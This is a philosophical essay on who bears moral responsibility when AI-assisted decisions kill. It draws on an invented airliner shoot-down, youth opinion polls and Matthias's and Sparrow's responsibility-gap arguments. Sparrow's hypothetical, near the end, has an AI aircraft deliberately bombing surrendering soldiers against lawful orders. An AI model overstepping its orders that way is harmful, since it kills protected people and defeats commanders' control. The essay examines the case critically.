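# Moral responsibility for life-or-death decisions made with AI: designers, operators and machines

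## What does it mean to be responsible for a machine's decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to life-or-death decisions. Air-defence software sorts approaching aircraft into hostile and harmless, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian or fails to, and a hospital program recommends a treatment to a doctor. Each case involves the people who built the system, the people who chose to use it, and often someone who was monitoring it at the time. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these people is morally responsible when someone dies. Some argue that in certain cases nobody is, and a few argue that the machine itself might be.

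Part of the disagreement comes from the words "responsible" and "decision". "Responsible" has at least five meanings that matter here, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) marks a machine's "decisions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from people's. A machine's decision in this sense is an output, such as a classification or a plan, and the word does not imply that the machine understood or chose anything.

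### An invented case

In an invented case, a missile battery runs software that classifies approaching aircraft. The software classes one aircraft as hostile, and the screen shows a confidence of 95 per cent. The battery will fire unless its operator vetoes the launch within 20 seconds. She does not, and the missile destroys the aircraft, which turns out to be an airliner.

Five parties had a hand in this:

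- The engineers chose the data, trained the classifier and tested it.
- The firm employed the engineers, set their deadlines and sold the system.
- The procurement office accepted the test results and bought the system for the armed forces.
- The commander put it to use at that place, with that time limit.
- The operator sat at the screen.

The engineers and the firm are the designers. The commander is the deployer, the one who decides to put a system to use.

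### Five meanings of "responsible"

Many classifications of these meanings, including Porter and colleagues', go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The simplest meaning is causal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. For Porter and colleagues, a person causes an event if she supplies one necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to bring it about. By that test all five parties caused the deaths, so causation cannot single one out. The missile would not have been launched without the classifier, the sale, the purchase, the commander's order or the operator's silence.

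Being to blame requires more. Blaming the operator means holding the deaths against her, resenting what she did, and perhaps demanding an apology or a punishment. Porter and colleagues think she deserves this only if she helped cause the deaths, had enough control and knowledge, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another.

Owing an explanation, which philosophers call answerability, is a lighter burden. It means that others may fairly demand someone's reasons for what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to meet that demand without being blamed. The person can offer a justification, denying that there was any fault. The commander, for example, might show that his settings were right, given what a real attack would have done. Or the person can offer an excuse, admitting a fault but showing that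 blame would be unfair, for instance because nobody could have expected the commander to know about a software defect.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who did nothing wrong must answer for a harm. David Shoemaker thinks she need not, at least where nobody could have foreseen the harm, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. Baum and colleagues, who include Maximilian Kiener, adopt his reply that anyone with a duty to guard against harms of that type had an earlier opportunity, when she could still take precautions. On this view the commander must answer for the airliner even if he did everything his post required. Porter and colleagues tie the request for reasons to control and knowledge, so on their view a commander who lacked either would have nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues worked out their account for one person supervising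 a software agent that handles her correspondence, and they set aside cases with several supervisors, so applying it to a missile battery is an extrapolation.

In a fourth sense, responsibilities are duties that people have before anything has gone wrong, such as a lawyer's duties to a client. The engineers had a duty to test the classifier, and the commander had a duty to learn what traffic crossed his sector. Blame and answerability concern what has already happened, but according to a principle of the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which Baum and colleagues rely, what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. A duty can itself be a bad one, however. Porter and colleagues ask whether it is clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unrealistic to expect the driver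 of a self-driving car to take over instantly. The same doubt applies to a 20-second veto over an aircraft that the operator cannot see.

Owing compensation is a separate kind of responsibility. If a delivery driver carelessly dents a parked car, the driver's employer may have to pay, though the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and *What's my role?* (2024), which applies Hart's categories to safety-critical AI, notes that it can fall on someone who did not help cause the harm. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The firm might therefore owe the passengers' families money even if nobody in it deserves blame, and the families could be paid without learning why the airliner was shot down.

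Compensation also differs from answerability in that it can be divided. The more one party pays, the less remains for the others to pay. Baum and colleagues write that responsibility, in the sense of answerability, is "not a pie", and that two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Finding a fault in the engineers' tests would not by itself reduce what the commander has to explain.

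### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for deserving praise or blame for an action. One is the control condition, which requires that the person had enough control over the action. A bus passenger who shoves his neighbour is to blame for hurting her, but not if he was thrown against her when the bus braked. Porter and colleagues put the condition in terms of choice, requiring that the person could practically have chosen not to cause the event, for example because she was not acting under duress.

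Philosophers have long disagreed about whether control always requires the ability to do otherwise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man named Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain action, but Jones performs it for his own reasons before Black needs to step in. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible for it. Critics reply that he did have an alternative, since he could have acted under Black's pressure instead of on his own. The operator could have pressed the veto, but it is unclear whether a button and 20 seconds gave her enough control. Research on "meaningful human control" addresses how much more she needs. The term means control good enough for a system to follow human reasons and for a person to answer for what it does.

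The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems he is not to blame. The entry distinguishes four things he might have to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow, and what he could do instead.

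Philosophers disagree about how specific his foresight must be. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The looser requirement makes it much harder for designers to plead ignorance. The engineers surely never pictured that flight on that evening, but they may well have known that a classifier of this kind would sooner or later mistake a harmless aircraft for a hostile one.

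Ignorance is often a good excuse. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn give the case of someone who sweetens a friend's tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. They find little disagreement that she is excused, provided that her ignorance was not her own fault. But suppose that John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread and walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill. Most philosophers hold that such ignorance, which they call culpable, does not excuse him, or at least not completely. So an engineer who skipped the tests on civil air traffic cannot escape blame by saying that he did not know how the classifier handled airliners.

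W. D. Ross and, more recently, Holly Smith have questioned the majority view. Michael Zimmerman accepts it, but argues that if blame requires awareness, John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. If he did not know, one has to look for a still earlier act that he knew to be wrong, and often there will be none. This argument would excuse many careless people. Zimmerman's opponents answer with cases of forgetting. For example, a babysitter who has been told of a child's allergy, but does not think of it at lunch and serves the wrong food, seems to be at fault. That answer fits ordinary practice better, since few people would excuse a firm because its managers never thought about safety.

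In other cases, every party involved in a death may appear to fail one condition or the other, so blame seems called for but nobody qualifies for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How much control and knowledge an operator has depends partly on her position in relation to the system. People usually describe this position in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines three such positions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input.

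The operator in the invented case is on the loop. If the commander had put her in the loop, with the same screen and the same 20 seconds, the battery would have waited for her approval, and her silence would have saved the airliner. But neither label guarantees good supervision. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. An in-the-loop operator who approves everything has little more control.

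A related distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system makes a recommendation and a person then decides, as when a program suggests a dose and the doctor prescribes it. In 2023 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition, which explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. The invented battery therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, even though its operator has a veto. If the software had only coloured the aircraft red on a display and left her to decide whether to launch, it would have been decision support.

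Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril, which can run a whole mission with the operator only on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, users in the field still had a person make the final decision on each attack. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition.

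### Why trained systems are harder to predict

An engineer who writes an air-defence rule by hand might tell the program to flag any aircraft that flies low and fast and sends no civil identification signal. It may be a poor rule, but people can read it, work out what the program will do with a given aircraft, and find the faulty line after an accident. A trained classifier has no such line because nobody writes its rule. Instead, engineers collect records of past flights, each labelled hostile or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts a large number of internal values until the outputs match the labels. Engineers then find out how the classifier behaves largely by testing it, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

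The operator's 95 per cent has the same weakness. Suppose that half of the aircraft in the training records were hostile and that the figure is accurate for that mixture, so that 19 of every 20 aircraft that receive it are hostile. The commander then sets up the battery beside a civil air route, where one approaching aircraft in a thousand is hostile. If both kinds look the same on radar as they did in training, the odds that this aircraft is hostile are now 19 to 999, a chance of less than 2 per cent, but the screen still shows 95. An engineer could have worked this out in advance and the commander could have asked, but the operator had no way to discover it in 20 seconds.

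### Deciding and answering

Who should make a decision and who should answer for it are separate questions, though people who argue about such systems often confuse them. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, including what the crew did while the captain slept. An army could likewise let a machine decide when to fire, but name a commander in advance who must account for every missile. It could also require a human to decide on each launch and still have nobody it could fairly blame, if it gives that person only a number and a countdown.

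Evidence that a machine mistakes fewer airliners for bombers than people do is a reason to let the machine decide, but it doesn't settle who must answer to the victims' families when the machine is wrong. The claim that those families deserve an explanation from a human being supports making someone answerable, but a further argument is needed to show that the same person must also decide whether to fire.

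## Do young people want humans to remain responsible?

Pollsters often ask whether AI should take part in life-or-death decisions, but they rarely ask who should be held responsible when such a decision kills the wrong person. In a few surveys, they also ask whether AI should have authority over people at all.

### Whom students in Geneva held responsible

The most direct evidence on who should be held responsible is old and comes from students at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. In December 2019, Professor Paola Gaeta and a team of researchers and PhD students launched a survey there about AI in weapons, with some questions about self-driving cars. Victoria Priori's *Artificial Intelligence, a Technology in Need of Answers* (2021) reports that more than 59 per cent of the students thought weapon systems should not use AI, and more than 90 per cent strongly opposed using AI-based weapons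 against human targets without human supervision. Roughly three in ten must therefore have opposed this unsupervised use without rejecting AI weapons altogether.

The students also considered a weapon that mistakenly kills a large number of civilians. A majority held the person who deployed it responsible for the war crime when the soldier had some control over it. A majority also did so when no human supervised it, even though philosophers are most inclined to suspect a responsibility gap in that case. But when a self-driving car kills a person by mistake, 61 per cent held the software developer responsible.

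Priori explains the switch from blaming the deployer to blaming the developer by the purpose of each machine. She argues that weapons exist to kill, so neither the software nor its developer is to blame when a weapon kills someone. Nobody designs a car to kill people, so a car that does must have a bug, which is the developer's fault.

This explanation doesn't fit the case the students judged. A weapon's designers mean it to kill enemy fighters, not a crowd of civilians. Software that mistakes civilians for fighters has failed as plainly as car software that misses a pedestrian, so if one failure is a reason to blame the developer, the other is too. A fatal error also doesn't prove that there was a bug. In the airliner case, the classifier could mislead the operator without one, simply because the battery was beside a civil air route. Priori cites no answers in which students gave their reasons,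 so the explanation may be hers rather than theirs.

It seems more likely that the students were responding to the roles of the people involved. A soldier who deploys a weapon has decided to use lethal force at a particular place and time, and has a duty to find out who else might be there. A passenger in a self-driving car has only chosen how to travel. The soldier's real counterpart is the company that put the car on the road, but Priori introduces the puzzle as a choice between the passenger and the software developer. If the students saw it that way too, the developer was the only professional left to blame. The mention of a war crime may also have influenced them, since people associate war crimes with soldiers and commanders far more than with programmers.

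Another case could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a soldier sends out an unarmed, self-driving supply truck and it runs over a villager. If Priori's account is right, students would blame the developer, because nobody built the truck to kill. If the soldier's role is what matters, most of them would still blame the soldier.

The Geneva team also asked about a self-driving car that can either stay on its path and kill five people or change path and kill one. Only 25 per cent of the students thought the car's programming alone should make this decision on the spot. It is unclear what the other 75 per cent wanted. Some may have imagined a passenger seizing the wheel, but no passenger could weigh five lives against one in the moment before a crash. A person could realistically make the choice only in advance, for example by writing a rule into law or into the software, and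 others may have had that in mind.

Priori's article gives no sample size. If 100 randomly selected students answered, the true share who blamed the developer could be anywhere between about 51 and 71 per cent from sampling error alone. With 50 students, it could be less than half. The figure of more than 90 per cent is more reliable, because even a small sample would still indicate a large majority. But these were students at one graduate school of international affairs, answering a questionnaire about weapons and war, and their views may not be typical of people their age.

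### Would students hold the machine responsible?

If young people were willing to blame the machine itself, they might have less reason to blame people. Two relevant surveys of students seem to contradict each other.

*SCU Students on AI Ethics*, Dreiman's summary of a survey from the 2020–21 academic year, reports that 65.5 per cent of students at Santa Clara University in California said an AI model should be morally responsible for its outputs. Yet 71.4 per cent said that even an AI with human-level or greater intelligence should not have a moral status similar to that of humans. If the same students answered both questions, at least 36.9 per cent held both views.

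Dreiman calls this a mismatch, but it is one only if anything that can be responsible must also have a moral status like ours. Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, whose acts can be right or wrong and who can be responsible for them, from a moral patient, a being that can be wronged. A baby is a patient but not an agent. Some people see companies as agents but not patients. They blame an oil company for a spill but don't think anyone could be cruel to it. A student could likewise think that an AI can be responsible but can't be wronged.

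The students may also have meant something weaker. "Should be morally responsible" can express the hope that engineers will build models that behave well, as when a parent says a teenager should be responsible. It can also mean that the product is at fault rather than its user, which in practice would point to the company that made it. Even students who literally blamed the model may still have held people responsible. Baum and colleagues argued, about answerability, that one party's share does not shrink because another party also has a share.

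Dreiman does not state the sample size, but it was probably small. The published percentages would fit about 85 students. For example, 50.6, 22.4 and 27.1 per cent reported high, medium and low trust in self-driving cars, which would be 43, 19 and 23 students out of 85. This is only a guess, because a larger sample could produce the same percentages. If it is right, the 65.5 per cent figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

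A better-documented survey at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland points in the opposite direction. For *Between Adoption and Doubt* (2024), Schenk, Müller and Keiser invited every enrolled student to complete an online questionnaire in May and June 2023. Only about one in ten respondents agreed that AI could be responsible for its behaviour. Fewer than 15 per cent thought that AI has moral value or should have moral rights. This was far below the figures for humans and chimpanzees, but more than twice the figure for an ordinary computer program.

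The wording may explain much of the gap between one in ten and two in three. The Lucerne students judged whether AI *could* be responsible, which is a question about what AI is, while the Santa Clara students judged whether it *should* be, which is easier to read as a question about what people ought to demand of it. The Lucerne students could also choose a neutral midpoint on a five-point scale. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and 70 per cent of the Lucerne respondents had used a chatbot. The two surveys alone cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

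The Lucerne results deserve more weight, but they have weaknesses. The 440 participants were 12 per cent of the students invited, and between 267 and 354 of them answered each question about trust and responsibility. The participants' mean age was 27, and the oldest was 77. Schenk and colleagues left AI out of the survey's title to avoid attracting mainly people interested in AI, but the title they used, "new technologies – new responsibility?", may have attracted students who already had views on responsibility.

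Some students wanted AI's judgement even though they refused to hold it responsible. About a fifth could well imagine asking an AI for moral advice, and a quarter believed that an AI would be better than the Swiss population at recognising the better choice in a referendum. Delegating a decision to AI without holding it responsible need not be peculiar, although Schenk and colleagues find it so. A driver who follows a navigation system into a pedestrian zone has let the device choose the route, but few people would hold the device responsible. Such delegation becomes a problem when the person who follows the advice cannot check it.

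Only 26 per cent of the Lucerne students considered AI developers trustworthy, while 18 per cent trusted AI systems themselves and 14 per cent trusted companies that use AI. Many gave neutral answers, particularly about developers and companies. So a student who refuses to let AI take the blame may still doubt that its designers and deployers will behave responsibly.

### Who should decide: the polls of 2026

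Recent polls deal mostly with who should decide. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows the best comparison between generations, because interviewers dialled random telephone numbers instead of relying on volunteers from an online panel. Between 19 and 23 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, they asked 1,397 US adults, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" The table gives the answers, in per cent, to this and two other questions from the poll.

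| Generation (years of birth) | Support AI selecting targets | Oppose it | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | Want AI and a human together to read medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 24 | 69 | 26 | 85 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 27 | 60 | 25 | 81 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 42 | 47 | 21 | 84 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 49 | 40 | 15 | 83 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 47 | 32 | 6 | 71 |

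Gen Z opposed AI target selection by nearly three to one, while Baby Boomers leaned toward supporting it. Even if only 150 respondents were Gen Z, sampling error would be about eight points in either direction, far less than the 29-point gap between the two generations.

Young people trust AI's information about as much as Millennials do, and more than older generations do, so a belief that AI makes too many mistakes probably does not explain their opposition to AI target selection. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, attributes the opposition to doubts about AI and about who develops and controls it. The doubts about who controls it fit the age pattern somewhat better. Fifty-two per cent of Gen Z said that the people and organisations leading AI development do not represent their interests, compared with 43 per cent of Baby Boomers and 19 per cent of the Silent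 Generation. Millennials were even more likely to say this, at 56 per cent, yet they were a little less opposed to AI target selection than Gen Z.

Young Americans seem to dislike military AI in general. Quinnipiac University also asked about the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes, and 58 per cent of Gen Z opposed that, compared with 44 per cent of all adults. That 14-point gap is nearly as large as the 18-point gap on selecting targets, so only a small part of the difference between Gen Z and all adults seems specific to lethal decisions.

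The question about targets also leaves out whether a person approves the choice. AI that selects targets could be an autonomous weapon, or a decision-support system whose suggestions go to an officer. Someone who answered "oppose" might accept AI suggestions as long as an officer decides, or might reject AI at any stage. So the 69 per cent is evidence of opposition to AI in targeting, but we can't infer from it what kind of human control would satisfy respondents.

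Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 US adults of all ages online a month earlier, on 25 February, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. In that poll, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 56 per cent of Republicans but only 20 per cent of Democrats favoured AI target selection. The two polls used different methods, but a plausible reading is that Americans of both parties want a person to make the final decision and disagree about how much AI may do before that.

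It is unclear how firm that wish is. Three-quarters of the adults in Morning Consult's poll also said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. People whose only reason is reliability should change their minds if the machines improve, but those who believe that only a human may decide to kill a human being should not. The memo doesn't separate these groups or give results by age.

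The medical question in the table comes closer to separating them. Interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 2 per cent of Gen Z would then rely on the AI alone, while 11 per cent would rely on a human alone and 85 per cent wanted both. Gen X and Baby Boomers answered almost identically, so the young are no more attached to human doctors than older people are. O'Neill interprets these answers as a lack of trust in AI. But respondents were told only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not how it compared with an AI and a human working together. A patient could want both because they expect the pair to catch more tumours than either alone, without caring who is responsible for mistakes.

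Other polls of American adults show that opinion on military AI can change easily. In a Gallup poll reported by Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when respondents imagined another country working on them. Many people have also heard little about how armies already use AI. In a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, reported by Mother Jones in September 2026, only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. (The magazine's figures for "only a little" and "nothing at all" add up to more than 100 per cent, so only the 8 per cent is usable.) Respondents who have never thought about who checks a list of targets may well answer differently after a news story about one.

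Morning Consult also asked about designers' duties, and 67 per cent of adults said that private technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. The poll took place while the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such limits, and many respondents knew little about the dispute. The question concerns forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It leaves open whether a company that sets no limits deserves blame for a death, and whether setting limits is enough.

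In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 about AI in their daily lives. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* reports that 31 per cent said AI made them angry, up from 22 per cent a year before, while the share who felt excited fell by 14 points to 22 per cent. IT-Online's *Gen Z is more resentful of AI as adoption stagnates* (2026) reports that fewer than a fifth would choose AI over a human for services such as tutoring, financial advice or customer service. Young people who want a human for these services probably also want one to decide whether to fire a missile, though their preference may come from wanting company or patience, which have little to do with responsibility.

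### Would young voters put AI in command?

Some young people might let machines decide if that saved lives. For *Millennials on War* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross had the polling firm Ipsos ask 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries, including Syria, Nigeria, Russia and the United States, what would happen if robots and drones replaced human combatants. Thirty-six per cent expected more civilian casualties, 32 per cent fewer, and 24 per cent no difference. The youngest respondents are now 27, and AI has changed a great deal since the survey, so these figures may not reflect what young people think today.

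The question asked for a prediction and didn't ask about responsibility. It matters because 78 per cent of the same respondents thought that combatants should avoid civilian casualties as much as possible, even if this hindered military objectives. For someone whose main concern is civilian lives, the case for human control partly depends on whether machines would kill more or fewer civilians, and this generation had no settled view on that.

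Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, the American polling company Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online. The poll was a joint project with its sponsor, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) also names the website StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. The pollsters asked whether, if AI keeps improving, respondents would back a plan to put an advanced AI in command of all the world's largest militaries, with the "express purpose" of reducing deaths in war.

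Thirty-five per cent of voters supported the proposal (15 per cent strongly), 56 per cent opposed it (40 per cent strongly) and 9 per cent were unsure. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found more support among voters aged 18 to 24 (40 per cent) than among those aged 35 to 39 (30 per cent). The Washington Times (2025) reported that 49 per cent of conservatives were in favour, compared with 33 per cent of moderates and 24 per cent of liberals.

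The wording favours a yes. The question opens with a reminder that wars are raging, supposes that AI will get better, and then gives a purpose that hardly anyone could oppose. It doesn't mention that the system might fail or fall into the wrong hands, or whether anyone could override it. Respondents might take the stated purpose for a likely result, although the young people in the ICRC survey were divided on that point. An AI in charge of all the largest militaries would also have few great powers left to fight, so some people may have said yes simply because they wanted peace.

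One sentence of context can noticeably change survey answers. In the same survey, the ICRC told half of the respondents that a United Nations convention bans torture under any circumstances. In that half, 59 per cent called torture unacceptable in all circumstances, compared with 55 per cent in the other half. In the United States the difference was ten points. If the life-saving clause had a ten-point effect on young Americans, support without it would be about 25 per cent. This comparison is rough because the topics are very different. The pollsters could have measured the clause's effect directly by leaving it out for half of their sample.

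Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland Institute's Emerging Issues Center, saw an "AI strong man mentality" among young Americans in the results and blamed it on disillusionment with failing institutions. Answers to the other questions partly support him, since 41 per cent would give an advanced AI control of most public policy and 36 per cent would let it determine people's rights. But these questions were also loaded, because respondents first read that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, or with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. About a third of these voters would accept an AI commander, but a clear majority refused one even though the wording encouraged them to agree.

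Forty per cent of voters aged 18 to 24 supported transferring command from generals to a machine that is supposed to save lives, while 24 per cent of Gen Z told Quinnipiac University that they support the military using AI to select targets. The pollsters interviewed different groups by different methods, which may explain some of the gap. The proposals also differ, since the second would give generals a new tool rather than replace them. A young person who distrusts governments could consistently reject the tool and accept the replacement, wanting less human control because of how humans have used it.

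Even her answer would leave open who she thinks is responsible, because Rasmussen Reports did not ask. An AI commander would exist only because governments had built it and handed it their forces, so someone who supports the plan may expect those governments to answer for what it does, or may think that nobody should have to.

### What pollsters would have to ask

There is fairly strong evidence that young people want humans to make life-or-death decisions. Most young Americans oppose AI in target selection, most of the likely voters under 40 oppose AI command of armies, and nearly all the Geneva students opposed unsupervised weapons against people. There is much less evidence about who young people think should bear moral responsibility when a decision made with AI kills someone. Of the groups surveyed, only the Geneva students were asked this directly, and they are not a representative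 sample of young people.

Such a survey could start from a short story like that of the airliner, because people find it easier to judge a case than a principle. The story should name the engineers, the firm, the commander and the operator, and say what each of them knew and could have done. Respondents would then answer separate questions:

- Who deserves blame for the deaths, and how much?
- Who should have to explain to the families what happened and why?
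- Who should pay compensation?
- Who had a duty beforehand to prevent this?

For each question, respondents should be able to name several parties, the AI system, or nobody. Asking for a single name or for shares that add up to 100 per cent, as pollsters often do, would force them to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity. The option "nobody" is needed to find out whether young people see a responsibility gap. Anyone who picks the AI system should then be asked whether that excuses the humans.

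Different respondents should read different versions of the story. In some the operator would have to approve the launch, in others she could only veto it, and in others there would be no operator. The pollsters could test why the Geneva students switched from the soldier to the developer by changing the setting from a missile battery to a self-driving car or a hospital, with a deployer in every version. They should also tell some respondents that the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do. Those who still want a human to decide have a reason other than accuracy, and the pollsters could ask what it is.

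The sample would have to be random and include older adults, to show whether an opinion is specific to young people or shared across ages. To detect a difference of ten percentage points between two age groups with reasonable confidence, pollsters need about 400 people in each group. They would need another 400 per group for each additional version of the story if they wanted to compare the age groups on each version separately.

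## Can a machine cause a death for which no one is responsible?

Some philosophers would support blaming nobody for the destruction of the airliner. They argue that a machine that learns can kill when no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame, and that the machine cannot deserve it either. Critics reply that somebody was careless in each such case, that the death was an accident like many others, or that little is lost if nobody is to blame.

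### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, where the operating manual determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If someone sets fire to her house with a candle that burns normally, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

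Learning machines, he argues, upset this arrangement:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, in response to surroundings that its makers did not choose.
3. Its makers therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Its operator often cannot either, because the machine has information that she lacks or works too fast for her to supervise.
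5. So there are harms for which it is not fair to blame anybody.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower. The control program uses reinforcement learning, so it tries actions and adjusts to the results. During a week-long conference, it might learn to keep idle lifts waiting at the conference floor, which it has to unlearn afterwards. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A program that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the engineers could not have removed them all in advance. Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot do without such machines and must therefore find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in morality and law.

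The argument depends on how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. The engineers could not have predicted that the lifts would strand this man on this day, but they may well have known how often the lifts would strand somebody. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, a lift may still make errors, so the figure does not help to settle who is responsible.

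That seems wrong. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge can't tell which car he will hit, or whether he will hit one, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. Another of Matthias's examples counts against him. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its programmer has set it to raise false alarms rather than miss a tumour. Matthias says it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. Matthias may be right, but the programmer is excused because he did the best he could. He foresaw the false alarms and chose them over missed tumours.

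The airliner case as first described has no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias had in mind, because the classifier stopped learning before the firm delivered it, and an engineer could have calculated how badly its confidence figure would mislead an operator beside a civil air route. To create a gap, suppose instead that the engineers did that calculation and corrected the figure, the commander checked their work, and the software went on learning from the aircraft it tracked. For several nights, enemy drones hid behind airliners that were coming in to land. The classifier learned to treat that approach path as a sign of attack and fired on an airliner.

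Nobody predicted this error, but somebody decided to let the software go on learning beside an air route, and anyone who makes that decision can foresee that the software may learn something false. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether the decision was reasonable. It may have been reasonable if the drones were killing people every night and software that did not go on learning kept missing them.

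### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it, and considers three candidates.

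Sparrow first considers the programmers. If they were negligent, they are responsible. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. The weapon also learns from experience, so it may make choices that the programmers did not predict or encourage. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

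The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility, because armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He also rules out the machine, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

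Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because an army may fight only by means for which people can justly hold someone responsible. He grants that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. Holding nobody responsible would be unjust to the victims, but an army that declared the commander responsible would risk punishing him for something he did not control.

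This argument depends mainly on Sparrow's idea of autonomy. He holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false as a general rule. A gang leader who orders an adult to commit a murder is responsible for it, although the killer could have refused. The rule is more plausible when the order was lawful and the subordinate departed from it, as Sparrow's machine does. People don't normally blame a commander for a massacre that he neither ordered nor had reason to expect, but they can still blame the human soldiers who carried it out.

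Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be responsible for them. When these children kill civilians, he writes, no one is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. It assumes that most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible. The chapter is more convincing than Sparrow about the children, but arming a child is wrong whatever happens next, and this may be why the officer seems so clearly to blame. Applying the same verdict to machines would require showing that sending out the machine was wrong too.

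Sparrow does think it wrong to use autonomous weapons, which creates a difficulty for him. A commander who uses a weapon he knows is unethical has done something blameworthy, and it is hard to see why he should escape blame for the resulting deaths. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for taking a forbidden risk while nobody is to blame for the deaths themselves, though the families of the dead might not find that distinction important.

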